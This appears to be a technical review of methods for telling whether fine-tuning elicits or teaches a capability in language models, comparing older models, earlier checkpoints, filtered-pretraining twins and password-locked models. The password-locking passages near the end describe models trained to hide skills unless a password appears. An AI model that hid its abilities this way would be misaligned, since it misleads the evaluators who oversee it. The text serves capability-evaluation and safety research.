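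Large datasets may smooth out a jump in capability between model sizes. DeepSeek made its R1-Distill family by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on about 800,000 R1 solutions (TheSequence, 2026, *The Trace Is the Teacher*). Laber and colleagues found that capability in this family grew with size, but with diminishing returns. The comparison is loose because they tested the models only after fine-tuning and on different problems from those in the 29-trace experiment. Still, the result fits Snell and colleagues' finding that more data lets weaker models acquire a skill.

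The most informative experiment would vary both model size and the amount of data. If the jump moves from 14 billion parameters to 3 billion with ten times as many demonstrations, the smaller models could learn from the data but needed more of it. If the smaller models still gain nothing, they probably lack something that these demonstrations don't supply. Neither result fully separates the skill from capacity, because both tend to grow with size. To separate them, the evaluator needs a weaker model that is as large as the target.

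## Models of an older generation as the baseline

A model from an earlier generation can be as large as the target. Alibaba's Qwen1.5 and Qwen2.5, for example, both come in a 32-billion-parameter version with the same architecture. If an older model of the same size gains less from the same data, size can't be the reason.

That still leaves many possible reasons, because developers usually train newer models on more text, choose the text more carefully and include more material that resembles the tests. Two studies have compared generations after identical fine-tuning, and their results seem to conflict. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned 56 models on large datasets and found that the newer models lost their lead over the older ones. But when Ye and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen generations on 800 worked solutions, the newer model scored far higher.

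### How fine-tuning removed the newer models' lead

The 56 models had between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues counted a model as newer if its developers trained it after November 2023, because technical reports from around that time began to describe practices that prepare models for tests. Some developers mixed instructions and answers into the pretraining text, for instance. To compare the two groups at equal pretraining compute, the researchers fitted this formula:

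A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε

- A is the model's accuracy on the test.
- C is its pretraining compute, estimated as 6 × parameters × tokens of training text.
- c is the point of emergence, here the level of log compute below which models only guess.
- α is how steeply accuracy rises with log compute above that point.
- N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute.
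- r is the accuracy of random guessing, which is 25% on MMLU.
- ε is the part of the score that the other terms don't explain.

Suppose accuracy on MMLU starts at 25% with 10²² operations and rises by 20 points with each tenfold increase in compute. An older model trained with 10²³ operations would then score 45%. A newer model with the same compute would score about 52%, because θ, the newer models' advantage at equal compute, was about 7 points on MMLU.

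Models trained with similar compute can differ widely in size. Llama 3 8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens and Llama 2 70B on 2 trillion, so both used between 7 and 9 × 10²³ operations. Under the formula, Llama 2 70B is a fair baseline for Llama 3 8B, although Llama 2 70B has almost nine times as many parameters.

Before fine-tuning, the lead θ was about 19 points on GSM8K. After fine-tuning, it was no longer significantly different from zero on MMLU or GSM8K, but the GSM8K estimate is less precise. In one version of the analysis, the remaining lead was −0.4 points on MMLU (standard error 0.9) and 0.0 on GSM8K (standard error 3.2). The GSM8K estimate is therefore compatible with a true lead of 6 points, almost a third of the original.

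Fine-tuning made the older models' MMLU accuracy follow compute more closely. A straight line relating accuracy to log compute explained 63% of the variation beforehand and 95% after training on 64,000 examples. Models with more pretraining still did better, so the lead must have disappeared for some reason other than every model reaching the same score.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested the method on a lead whose cause they knew. They fine-tuned copies of the older models to give them a lead, then removed it with further fine-tuning. A single pass over the data gave the copies a slightly larger lead than the newer models had. The researchers expected this, because all the copies had practised the task and some newer models may not have.

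The researchers also trained a classifier to predict from a model's compute and accuracy whether it was newer or older. The classifier was right 65% of the time using MMLU scores and 74% using GSM8K scores, where chance would be 50%. When the older models were first trained on 64,000 examples, the classifier's accuracy fell to about 52% on both. A classifier trained on so few models could miss small differences, but these results show that practice can produce a lead like the newer models' and that more fine-tuning can remove it. The researchers didn't create a lead in any other way, so the experiments don't show whether fine-tuning would also remove a lead with a different cause.

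### What the older models gained

Many older models started at chance on MMLU and made double-digit gains after training on its training set. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) points out that MMLU tests general knowledge, while its training set focuses on reading comprehension. The older models must therefore have learned most of the facts in pretraining rather than from that set.

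Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found evidence for this by changing the format of the questions. In the usual version of MMLU, the model sees four options and picks a letter. In a "cloze" version, it sees only the question, and the evaluator checks which of the four answers the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation. The newer models had no significant lead in the cloze version.

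The researchers then made the opposite change to two other tests, ARC Challenge (school science questions) and HellaSwag (common sense), rewriting their usual cloze questions as multiple choice. The two generations did equally well on the cloze versions, but the newer models led on the multiple-choice versions by about as much as on MMLU. Fine-tuning on MMLU's training set removed that lead too. So the older models mainly lacked skill at answering multiple-choice questions, which they gained from the fine-tuning.

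An evaluator who used one of these older models as a control would probably count its whole gain as taught, even though learning the format during fine-tuning brought out knowledge the model already had. Testing the control in more than one format before fine-tuning would help to expose this error.

A model's age is also only a rough guide to how much test-like material it was trained on. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues repeated their analysis with the models divided by language instead of date. Models trained on both English and Chinese led those trained mainly on English by 9 points on MMLU and 12 on GSM8K, and fine-tuning removed this lead as well. Several of the bilingual families, including Baichuan and InternLM, predate November 2023. An evaluator who wants a control with little exposure to such material would do better to choose a model with known pretraining data, such as Pythia,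 whose curated text probably contains little that resembles the tests.

### The causal assumptions

The conclusion that practice caused the newer models' lead depends on a causal model with four variables: a model's date, its compute, its practice at the test task and its accuracy. The date affects both compute and practice. Compute may affect practice too, because a larger collection of text may contain more test-like material. All three affect accuracy. Nobody can observe practice directly, since most developers don't publish their data and it isn't clear which kinds of training should count. In simplified form, the model is

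practice = f(C) + φN + noise

accuracy = g(C) + ψN + γ · practice + noise

The functions f and g describe the influence of compute. φ is how much more the newer models have practised, and γ is how much a unit of practice adds to accuracy. ψ is any advantage of the newer models that doesn't come from practice or compute.

If practice saturates, it adds the same amount to every score after fine-tuning, so any lead the newer models keep at equal compute is ψ. To estimate the contribution of practice, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues subtract each model's score after fine-tuning from its score before. This cancels g(C) and ψN, because fine-tuning changes neither. The difference then depends on how much the model had already practised, and it is higher for the newer models by γφ on average.

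| Source of the newer models' lead | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Practice (γφ) | 7.1 points (standard error 1.8) | 16.8 points (3.2) |
| Anything else (ψ) | −0.4 points (0.9) | 0.0 points (3.2) |

These estimates assume that practice saturates and that fine-tuning has much the same effect as practice during pretraining. The classifier's failure to tell newer models from fine-tuned older ones supports the second assumption.

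The model also assumes that practice adds the same number of points to every language model, whatever its date. It has no term for a newer one that learns more from each example because its pretraining was better. Ye and colleagues claim this kind of advantage for Qwen2.5, but the comparison after fine-tuning might not reveal it even if it exists, because 600,000 examples could give the older models time to catch up.

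Even large datasets didn't remove the newer models' lead on every test. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested the fine-tuned models on five harder benchmarks without changing the training data. The lead almost vanished on GPQA and MuSR, and on BBH it fell by 40% and was no longer significant. It fell by only 19% on MMLU-Pro and 33% on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition problems, and remained significant on both.

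The researchers suggest that the training data was a poor match for these two tests. For example, most of its questions had four options, while those in MMLU-Pro have ten. When they cut the MMLU-Pro questions to four options, the remaining lead fell from 2.4 points to 1.6 and was no longer significant. This gives their explanation some support, but most of the lead remains. For MATH, they point to differences in how equations are written in the answers. Hard mathematics may also require something that the newer models had and the training examples didn't supply.

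### The two Qwen models

Ye and colleagues wanted to show that a few good examples are enough to bring out mathematical reasoning in a model with the right knowledge. They discarded the easier problems, had a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model try each remaining problem 32 times, and kept the 2,125 that it solved only one to three times. Three reasoning models then wrote solutions to these problems. The researchers scored the solutions for length and for words that suggest checking, exploration or logical connection, such as "verify", "perhaps" and "therefore", and kept the 800 with the highest scores.

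They fine-tuned Qwen1.5-32B-Chat and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on this data to find out how much the pretraining mattered. According to Ye and colleagues' page for the project's code, the 800-example dataset belongs to the latest version of the paper and an 817-example one to the first. The AIME 2024 scores changed between versions, but the contrast didn't:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After 817 examples (first version) | After 800 examples (latest version) |
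|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 16.5% | 57.1% | 63.3% |
| Qwen1.5-32B-Chat | Not given | 10.0% | 9.2% |

Qwen1.5's missing starting score matters because the gap is the difference between the two models' gains. Qwen2.5 gained 46.8 points in the latest version. Qwen1.5 can't have started below zero, so it gained at most 9.2 points, and the gap must be at least 37.6 points. If Qwen1.5 started no higher than Qwen2.5, the gap is at most 54.1 points.

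In the latest version, each model attempted the test's 30 problems four times, which reduces the effect of luck on individual answers but doesn't add problems. If the 30 problems are treated as a random sample, the 54.1-point difference in final scores has a standard error of about 10 points, so chance in the choice of problems can't explain it. If each model was trained only once, the variation between training runs is unknown.

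Qwen2.5's starting score is also uncertain. Both versions of the paper report 16.5%, but the first used 16 attempts per problem and the second scored 120 answers in total. No number of correct answers out of 120 rounds to 16.5%, so the figure probably comes from the first version. The rank-1 adapter study reported a starting score of 23.3% for the same model, which would reduce the minimum gap to about 31 points.

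Without Qwen1.5's starting score, the results on the easier MATH500 test don't show which model gained more. In the first version, Qwen2.5 rose from 79.4% to 94.8%, a gain of 15.4 points, while Qwen1.5 finished at 60.4%. If Qwen1.5 started below 45%, it gained more than Qwen2.5.

### Why the results differ

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues adjusted for pretraining compute, whereas Ye and colleagues matched the models' size. Later Qwen generations trained on more text. In the list of 56 models, for instance, the 7-billion-parameter version trained on 4 trillion tokens in Qwen1.5 and 7 trillion in Qwen2, the generation before Qwen2.5. More text at the same size means more compute, and in the larger study more compute still raised scores after fine-tuning. Qwen2.5 could therefore score higher than Qwen1.5 even if generation made no difference at equal compute.

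The studies also use very different amounts of data. The 600,000 mathematics examples are 750 times as many as the 800 worked solutions. The difference in tokens is smaller, about 200 million against at most 13 million, because the worked solutions are much longer. Ye and colleagues trained for 15 passes over the 800 solutions, against three passes over the mathematics examples in the other study. With those repetitions counted, the larger dataset might involve as little as three times as much training, but it still contains far more distinct problems.

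As in Snell and colleagues' experiments, more data let weaker models show a skill. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned the older models on MMLU's training set and tested them at intervals. Before fine-tuning, models needed about 10²² operations of pretraining compute, the level of Pythia 6.9B, to do better than chance. After 64,000 examples, they needed about 6 × 10²⁰, the level of Pythia 410M, which is about one-seventeenth as much. Nobody gave Qwen1.5 a comparable amount of competition mathematics, so its 9.2% measures only its performance after 800 examples.

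However, a large dataset helps only if its contents suit the task. When Ye and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 on 100,000 solutions from NuminaMath, its AIME score fell from 16.5% to 6.5%. With 114,000 solutions from OpenThoughts, it reached 50.2%, below the 63.3% it reached with their own 800 solutions. They blame the poor quality of the NuminaMath solutions, but their shorter style may also have mattered. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* also warns that one model can perform very differently on reasoning tests depending on which reasoning dataset it trains on first. A gap measured with one dataset may therefore not hold for another of the same size.

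The test's difficulty also matters. A GSM8K problem needs a few steps of school arithmetic, and the mathematics examples in the larger study average about 330 tokens. AIME problems are far harder, and Ye and colleagues let the models write up to 32,768 tokens for each answer. An older model might have learned the relevant theorems and still make a mistake partway through a long solution.

*Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) trained four pretrained models on the same 70,000 examples and then tested them on another difficult benchmark, the 500 software problems in SWE-bench Verified. The models ranked in the same order as before the training. That would happen by chance only once in 24 times, but it doesn't show whether the differences between the models grew or shrank. The paper treats the result only as a consistency check because it tested so few models.

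The two studies divide the generations at different points. Qwen1.5 is the older model in the AIME comparison but one of the newer ones in the study of 56 models, which dates it to January 2024. Its developers had included instruction data in pretraining, and it initially beat Pythia and Llama 2 on both MMLU and GSM8K. So Qwen1.5 had probably already been trained for the tests of its time, but it may have been trained on far fewer long competition problems than Qwen2.5.

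### Little data and ample data answer different questions

An invented extension of the protocol example shows how both results could come from the same pair of models. The control is now an older model of the target's size, and the evaluator has datasets of three sizes:

| Demonstrations | Target's score | Older control's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 5% | |
| 500 | 60% | 12% | 43 points |
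| 5,000 | 66% | 36% | 25 points |
| 50,000 | 70% | 68% | −3 points |

Training the older model on 500 demonstrations doesn't bring it to the target's level, so the target must have started with some advantage, which could be the skill itself or the ability to learn it quickly. Training the older model on 50,000 demonstrations of the same kind can make up for its weaker pretraining.

The older model's success after 50,000 demonstrations is no reason to think that the first 500 taught the target to find errors. The older model's failure after 500 also doesn't mean that it will remain harmless. An attacker with only 500 demonstrations would need the newer model, but one with 50,000 could use either.

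As in the Python experiments, the target's advantage can be roughly measured in data. The control passes 60% somewhere between 5,000 and 50,000 demonstrations, so it needs 10 to 100 times as many as the target.

Often, though, the larger dataset doesn't exist. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues acknowledge that suitable data may be expensive or unavailable for many tasks. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* gives the example of clinical decision-making, where medical experts would have to write the answers. Fifty thousand annotated laboratory protocols would be similarly hard to get.

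### Whether Qwen2.5 had already practised

Ye and colleagues attribute Qwen2.5's advantage to better pretraining data, particularly in mathematics and code. In their view, the model had already acquired the knowledge in pretraining, and the 800 solutions served as templates for using it. But Qwen2.5 may also have trained on many similar problems with worked solutions, in which case the fine-tuning would have elicited a skill it had already learned from them. This is much the same explanation that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues give for the newer models' lead on MMLU and GSM8K.

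Developers can produce such an advantage without putting any test questions into the pretraining data. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) selected pretraining text to suit ten benchmarks. Models trained on it matched the average performance of models trained on a strong existing selection with 55% as much compute, and that of models trained on unfiltered text with 21% as much. They beat every alternative on nine of the ten benchmarks, although the exception was MMLU for one of the two text collections. Choosing text to suit one benchmark often made models worse at others, so a newer model could have a large advantage on one benchmark that does not extend to others.

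The scores fit two explanations. If Qwen2.5 had practised similar problems before fine-tuning, it already had the skill, and most of the gap is probably elicited. If it had only the mathematical knowledge, the 800 solutions may have taught it to work through long problems, and Qwen1.5 may have known too little mathematics to learn this from them.

Qwen2.5's pretraining data may also have included the test itself. The 2024 competition took place early that year, about when Qwen1.5 came out and months before Qwen2.5's release in September. There is also separate evidence that Qwen2.5 memorised parts of some public mathematics tests. Ye and colleagues removed problems that overlapped with the tests from their own dataset, but they couldn't filter Qwen2.5's pretraining data.

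Memorised AIME answers are unlikely to explain all of Qwen2.5's improvement, because it also improved on tests that the researchers built from recent Chinese examinations to reduce the risk of memorisation. On problems from the 2024 Chinese high school mathematics league, its score rose from 27.3% to 84.2%. However, the comparison with Qwen1.5 covered only AIME and MATH500, which both use public problems. Running both models on problems written after Qwen2.5's release would show how much of the gap remains when neither could have seen the answers.

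A researcher could test the practice explanation by adapting the experiment that gave older models an artificial advantage. They would train Qwen1.5 on many competition problems with ordinary worked solutions, measure its score, and then train it on the same 800 examples. If the score rose to around 60% only after the last step, the earlier practice would have supplied what Qwen1.5 lacked. If the score stayed near 9%, that practice was not enough, and Qwen2.5's advantage probably came from something else in its training.

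## Earlier checkpoints and twins trained without the capability

Outsiders can't tell exactly how the pretraining text of Qwen1.5 differs from that of Qwen2.5. Two other controls match the target model more closely. An earlier checkpoint of the target was trained only on text that the target was also trained on, and a capability-removed twin is meant to lack only the text that would teach the skill.

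### Two checkpoints 5 billion tokens apart

The developers of OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter language model, have released checkpoints from throughout its training. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared the checkpoint from the end of pretraining, after 3,896 billion tokens, with one from 5 billion tokens into mid-training. Mid-training is a later stage that uses a smaller selection of high-quality and task-focused text. The later checkpoint had trained on only about 0.13% more text.

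The test consisted of newly generated arithmetic word problems in the style of GSM8K. Each checkpoint wrote four answers to each of 500 training questions, and the researchers stored them. A simulated coin toss then gave every answer a reward of 1 or 0, whether or not it was correct. Training made the rewarded answers to a question more likely and the others less likely. Both checkpoints trained on the same stored answers with the same rewards, using low-rank adapters that started from identical values. The researchers repeated this 16 times with new answers and new coin tosses, then tested the models on 200 other questions:

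| Checkpoint that wrote the answers | Checkpoint in training | Starting score | Average gain | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

The gap is 3.9 points with the earlier checkpoint's answers and 10.7 points with the later one's, before rounding. Both checkpoints had the same size, architecture, training material and rewards, so these can't explain the difference. It must come from the weights the two models started with, or from chance. The rewards can't have taught arithmetic, because coin tosses decided them, regardless of which answers were right. Researchers still dispute why random rewards improve some models at all.

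The later checkpoint's average gain from training on the earlier checkpoint's answers may be due to chance, because it depends on three runs that ended at 43.5%, 44% and 80%. The other 13 runs finished about 4 points below their starting score on average. In 9 of the 16 pairs of runs, the later checkpoint did worse than the earlier one. Only one of the six statistical tests that Mao and colleagues planned remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. It showed that training on those answers changed the later checkpoint's score more than the earlier one's, whether up or down. The best-supported result is therefore that the later checkpoint responded more to this training, which doesn't establish that it had more latent skill.

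Even if the gap is real, the experiment doesn't identify what in the weights produced it. The five billion tokens could have added arithmetic skill, familiarity with the format or both. Training on the same stored answer can also change two models differently, because one may already assign it a high probability and the other may not.

### Which checkpoint is the weaker one

The scoring program could also take its answer from the wrong problem, because it searched the whole output for a final answer and some models made up another question after answering the first. Mao and colleagues had planned a second scoring rule, which ignores everything after the start of a new question. With this rule, the earlier checkpoint started at 41.5% and the later one at 14.5%.

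An evaluator who used the first rule would choose the earlier checkpoint as the weaker control, but under the second rule it was much stronger than the later one. It also got worse with training, falling to 28.8% or 21.2% depending on whose answers it trained on, while the later checkpoint rose to 38.4% or 39.3%. The gap between the two models' changes grows to about 37 and 45 points, but this is no longer a comparison between a skilled target and an unskilled control. Mao and colleagues haven't validated the second rule, so it can't establish how good either model was at arithmetic. Still, the result is a reason to read a control's failed answers before treating its low score as a lack of skill.

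Training that rewards correct answers gives more reason to doubt that the earlier checkpoint lacked the skill. When each checkpoint trained on its own answers, the earlier one gained 79.5 points on average and the later one gained about 86, finishing near 99%. If the earlier checkpoint lacked the skill, the gap of about 6 points would mean that the rewards taught almost everything. But if it could already solve some 40% of the problems, much of its gain was elicited too. The gap may also be small because the later checkpoint had almost no room to improve further.

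With random rewards and their own answers, the same two checkpoints gained 4.3 and 26.8 points, a gap of 22.5. But the later checkpoint was an unusual target. Across the 12 mid-training checkpoints tested, the average change from random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to this gain of 26.8, and only three checkpoints gained more than 10 points. An evaluator who picked a checkpoint a few billion tokens later could have found no gap, or a negative one.

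### How far back to go

A checkpoint from just before the target model probably shares most of its latent skills, so a small gap between the two after training is little evidence of whether the data taught the skill or elicited it. An older checkpoint is more likely to lack the skill, but also more likely to lack other abilities.

In Mao and colleagues' earlier checkpoints, the gain from RL grew sharply with more pretraining. After 34 billion tokens, rewarding correct answers raised the arithmetic score by only 0.4 points. Two later checkpoints, at 462 and 839 billion tokens, both scored 3.5% before RL. When correct answers were rewarded, the best run reached 8.5% from the first and 55% from the second. Their average final scores differed by about 26 points.

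Because the starting scores match, the later checkpoint gained more whether gains are measured in percentage points or in odds. It did so in all four pairs of runs, although four pairs are too few for conventional statistical significance. But the model trained on 377 billion tokens between the two checkpoints. It may have learned to do arithmetic in that time, or only to follow a word problem well enough to learn the rest from the rewards.

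Training several checkpoints would show when the gain first appears, much as a series of model sizes does. If the developer also knows what text the model was training on at that point, the timing may suggest a cause. For example, a jump just after training on a large collection of laboratory manuals would be more informative than a gradual rise over a trillion tokens of web pages.

### When more pretraining makes fine-tuning harder

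An earlier checkpoint may learn better from the fine-tuning data than the target would. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained checkpoints of OLMo-1B to follow instructions. Before this training, the checkpoint with 3 trillion tokens of pretraining was better than the one with 2.3 trillion. Afterwards, it scored up to 3% lower on an instruction-following test and about 2% lower on a set of science questions. It did about as well as a checkpoint with half as much pretraining. The researchers chose a suitable learning rate for each checkpoint, so a poorly chosen rate doesn't explain the result.

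Their explanation is that longer pretraining makes a model more sensitive to changes in its weights. To test this, they pretrained small models on different amounts of text and added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had been pretrained for longer. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had a similar effect. The benefits of further pretraining outweighed the extra damage only up to a certain point.

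The small models also avoided a flaw in the OLMo-1B comparison. Developers usually lower the learning rate during pretraining, so checkpoints from one run differ in learning rate as well as in the amount of training text. Springer and colleagues trained every small model to the end of its learning-rate schedule. An evaluator who uses published checkpoints as controls can't do this, so part of any gap could come from comparing a finished model with an unfinished one.

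If the target is harder to fine-tune than the control, the gap between their gains will understate the elicited gain. Suppose the target would gain 30 points from the protocol demonstrations if it lacked the skill, but an earlier checkpoint gains 33 because it is easier to fine-tune. Treating all 33 points as taught then mislabels 3 points of the target's elicited gain. The gap can still serve as a lower limit on the elicited gain, unless the checkpoint is so early that it has trouble learning from the data.

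This effect may not matter for every target. Springer and colleagues didn't find it under the same conditions in 7-billion-parameter OLMo models pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens, and they didn't test RL. When they trained OLMo-1B to answer questions about images, longer pretraining hurt some of its other skills but not its score on that task. Evaluators can look for such damage by testing both models on unrelated tasks before and after fine-tuning. A lower learning rate reduces the damage but can also prevent a model from learning the new task.

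### A twin that never saw a plot twist

A twin can have as much pretraining as the target, which avoids comparing models at different stages. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* used one in 2023, with small models that write simple children's stories. The main models learned in pretraining to include requested features, such as plot twists, foreshadowing or a bad ending. The researchers then fine-tuned them to stop writing twists, using three methods and two learning rates. The twin's pretraining data contained no stories with twists.

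All the models then trained on stories with twists, and a classifier estimated how many of their own stories had one. Two of the six models that had lost the skill in fine-tuning started at 12%, the same level as the twin:

| Training steps | Twin without twists in pretraining | First matched model | Second matched model | Range for all six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% | 12% | 12–69% |
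| 30 | 31% | 56% | 44% | 44–88% |
| 300 | 44% | 69% | 81% | 50–81% |
| 3,000 | 81% | 75% | 81% | 75–94% |

The right answer is known in advance in this experiment because the six models had learned to write twists in pretraining and the twin hadn't. If the comparison works, the six should gain faster than the twin. After 30 and 300 steps, both matched models were ahead of the twin by 13 to 37 points, which correctly suggests that much of their gain was elicited. By 3,000 steps, the twin had caught up, so an evaluator who looked only at the final scores would wrongly conclude that the data had taught the skill to all of them.

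The twin learned to write twists from the data, but the other models didn't necessarily learn them the same way. Measuring the gains during training as well as at the end shows the difference, as does the prediction error on the new stories. That error fell quickly in the six models, within 30 to 300 steps, and never got as low in the twin. An evaluator who measured it in bits could therefore still have found a gap after the share of stories with twists had become equal.

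The percentages are rough. All but one are multiples of one sixteenth, so each may come from only 16 stories. If so, the first matched model's lead of 56% to 31% after 30 steps is nine stories to five, and that 25-point gap has a standard error of about 17 points. One of the other models fell from 88% to 50% between 30 and 300 steps. The overall pattern is more convincing than any single comparison because all six models were ahead of the twin at both intermediate points, although four of them had started higher.

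The paper's other control came closer to removing just one skill. In an artificial counting task, models learned to count how often a letter such as "a" appears in a string. The researchers then fine-tuned them to count "b" instead, and later retrained them to count "a". The control learned to count "b" in pretraining and was then trained to count "a", so it already knew how to count when that training began.

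Models that had practised counting both letters in pretraining recovered the skill within 100 to 1,000 steps. The control needed 4,500 steps to become perfect, and reached that only with the higher of two learning rates. But models with little pretraining on "b" took about 3,000 steps to recover, even though they had once counted "a" well. The control took only 1.5 times as long, so a skill that is hard to recover can look a lot like a new one.

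### Filtering a subject out of pretraining

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used twins on a larger scale in *Deep Ignorance*. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter language models, some on ordinary text and others on text filtered to remove potentially hazardous biology. All the models had the same architecture and trained on 550 billion tokens, with the filtered models repeating a small part of their data to make up for the missing documents. The researchers were studying whether filtering could make publicly available models safer, but the same design can test where a gain comes from.

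When trained further on text about the filtered subject, the filtered models resisted regaining the knowledge for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. This was more than ten times better than existing methods that suppress knowledge after pretraining. The tests used harmless questions as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

Like the story experiment, this one compares a skill that training has hidden with one that a model never learned. The hidden knowledge returned more easily, as expected if further training mostly elicits it. However, the story twin caught up completely, while the filtered models were still resistant after far more training. This may be because writing a twist is a general pattern that a model can pick up from examples, while a large body of facts takes longer to learn.

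The filtered models could also use the missing information when the researchers included it in the prompt, which suggests that they lacked the facts more than the ability to understand and apply them. This check is useful for any twin. If a twin can use the relevant facts when they are in its prompt, any failure to learn from the demonstrations is less likely to be because it couldn't follow them.

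But a filter rarely removes only one skill. O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little, and their stronger filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents using keywords alone. They saw no harm to unrelated skills, but the filter may also have removed closely related knowledge, since a document about ordinary biology could contain the same keywords. They also built a version with a weaker filter in the last stage of training, where a classifier checked the documents that the keywords had caught. They replaced the removed documents with ones the classifier had approved, to keep the amount of scientific text similar.

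The choice of filter therefore determines what counts as the skill. In the protocol example, a developer could train one twin without worked examples of protocol debugging and another without any laboratory biology. Comparing their gains would show how much of the target's advantage depends on its knowledge of biology.

The main obstacle to training a twin is the expense of a second pretraining run, not the filtering, which used less than 1% of the training compute in *Deep Ignorance*. Pretraining one of that paper's models took roughly 2.3 × 10²² operations, and a twin doubles that. For the largest commercial models, a second run would be extremely expensive. A developer could spend less by returning to a checkpoint and repeating only the last stage without the relevant text, but this removes only what the model would have learned in that stage.

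### Testing the baseline on skills hidden on purpose

Evaluators could learn how far to trust a control by trying it on models whose latent skills they already know. Greenblatt and colleagues built such models in 2024 by training them to perform well only when the prompt contains a password. For programming, they took a 7-billion-parameter model that could already write code and trained it to give good solutions when it saw the password and otherwise to imitate the poor solutions of Pythia-1B, a much smaller model.

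The model's score with the password measures its hidden skill. The researchers then fine-tuned it on good solutions without the password. On the tasks with long answers, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. One example can't teach a model to program, so nearly all of this gain must have been elicited. On MMLU, where each demonstration is only a letter, recovery took a few hundred examples.

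Pythia-1B would be a poor control, even though the locked model had learned to perform at its level. Greenblatt and colleagues had already fine-tuned Pythia-1B to imitate the strong model's solutions, because otherwise it often didn't make a real attempt at the task, so a few more similar demonstrations might add little. It is also only a seventh of the locked model's size. The gap between the two models would probably be large, which would correctly indicate elicitation, but a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned to program from the demonstrations might also be far ahead of Pythia-1B. Since the comparison could indicate elicitation in both cases, a correct result here wouldn't show that the method works.

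Changing the training data also gives some evidence about whether a gain was taught or elicited, without a weaker model. When the researchers trained locked models on solutions from Llama 7B, which were often wrong, the models became more accurate than Llama 7B. They can't have gained the extra accuracy simply by copying the solutions. Training on one branch of mathematics also restored performance on the others. Training on the weak model's own answers slightly improved results on two of the four tasks, but the researchers regard this effect as spurious.

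The amount of data needed to bring out a hidden skill depends on how it was hidden. Greenblatt and colleagues trained small models to apply sequences of simple functions to lists of numbers. Some learned the functions first and were locked afterwards, while others trained from random weights in the locked state. The second group needed two to four times as much data to recover to the same extent. *The Elicitation Game* used a different method of hiding skills, which made them harder to recover than ordinary password-locking did. If the fine-tuning data is too limited to unlock such a skill, both the target and the control will gain little, so the gap between them will be small even though the target has the latent capability.

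Greenblatt and colleagues' main experiments lack a model that matches the locked model's size and starting score but has never had the skill. To make one, the developer would have to leave programming out of pretraining, because training the strong programming model to give bad answers is just another way to hide the skill. The twist-free story model is the nearest existing example, but nobody has combined such a twin with a password-locked target whose hidden skill can be measured directly.

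The function task would be a practical place to start, since its models have only 18 million parameters and take little compute to train. In the locked state, they behave as if they had learned only 16 of the 32 functions. A researcher could train a twin on those 16 alone and give both models the same demonstrations of all 32. With a few demonstrations, the locked model should recover the other 16 functions while the twin still performs poorly on them, but with enough demonstrations the twin should learn them too. The number of demonstrations at which the gap closes would show when comparing the two models stops separating elicited gains from taught ones.

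## When the weaker model lacks the prerequisites

Suppose an evaluator fine-tunes a target model and a weaker control on the same 500 short proofs about whole numbers. One proof shows that the sum of two odd numbers is even by writing them as 2a + 1 and 2b + 1, then rewriting their sum, 2a + 2b + 2, as 2(a + b + 1), which is twice a whole number. On new statements, the target's success rate rises from 10% to 60% and the control's from 5% to 7%, so the target gains 48 percentage points more than the control.

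The control learned almost nothing because it can't do algebra. Without algebra, a model can't work out why 2a + 2b + 2 turns into 2(a + b + 1), and can at best copy the layout of a proof. The control's failure therefore doesn't show that the target already had the ability to prove things. The target may have started with only algebra and learned proof from the 500 examples, which the control couldn't follow.

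### What a prerequisite is

Algebra is a prerequisite in this example, meaning a skill or piece of knowledge that a model needs to learn the target skill from the given data. It is separate from proof, since a model could simplify expressions perfectly without knowing which expression would settle a claim. The evaluator can test algebra on its own with questions that need no proof, such as simplifying (2a + 1)(2b + 1).

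Prerequisites depend on the data. Proofs that explained every algebraic step, with plenty of exercises, might teach algebra, so a model wouldn't need to know it beforehand. If the reasoning in the proofs were in French, French would become a prerequisite, even for a test entirely in English. A model without French might be able to learn to write proofs but still learn little from these examples. A lack of algebra should show up in the control's wrong answers, since writing proofs takes algebra, but a lack of French would not, since the test is in English.

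### Why a better-prepared control may already have the skill

A control that has every prerequisite, including algebra, may also have the target skill latently, because models mostly learn algebra from textbooks, lecture notes and online forums that also contain proofs. If so, part of its gain would be elicited. A control that has never read a proof has probably read little algebra. A randomly initialised network certainly has no latent skill, but it can't read the examples.

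The earlier equation for the control's gain is C₁ − C₀ = T + h − m, where m is the points the control should have learned but missed, and h is what it gains from its own latent skill. A better-prepared control has a smaller m but tends to have a larger h, and the evaluator observes only the total gain.

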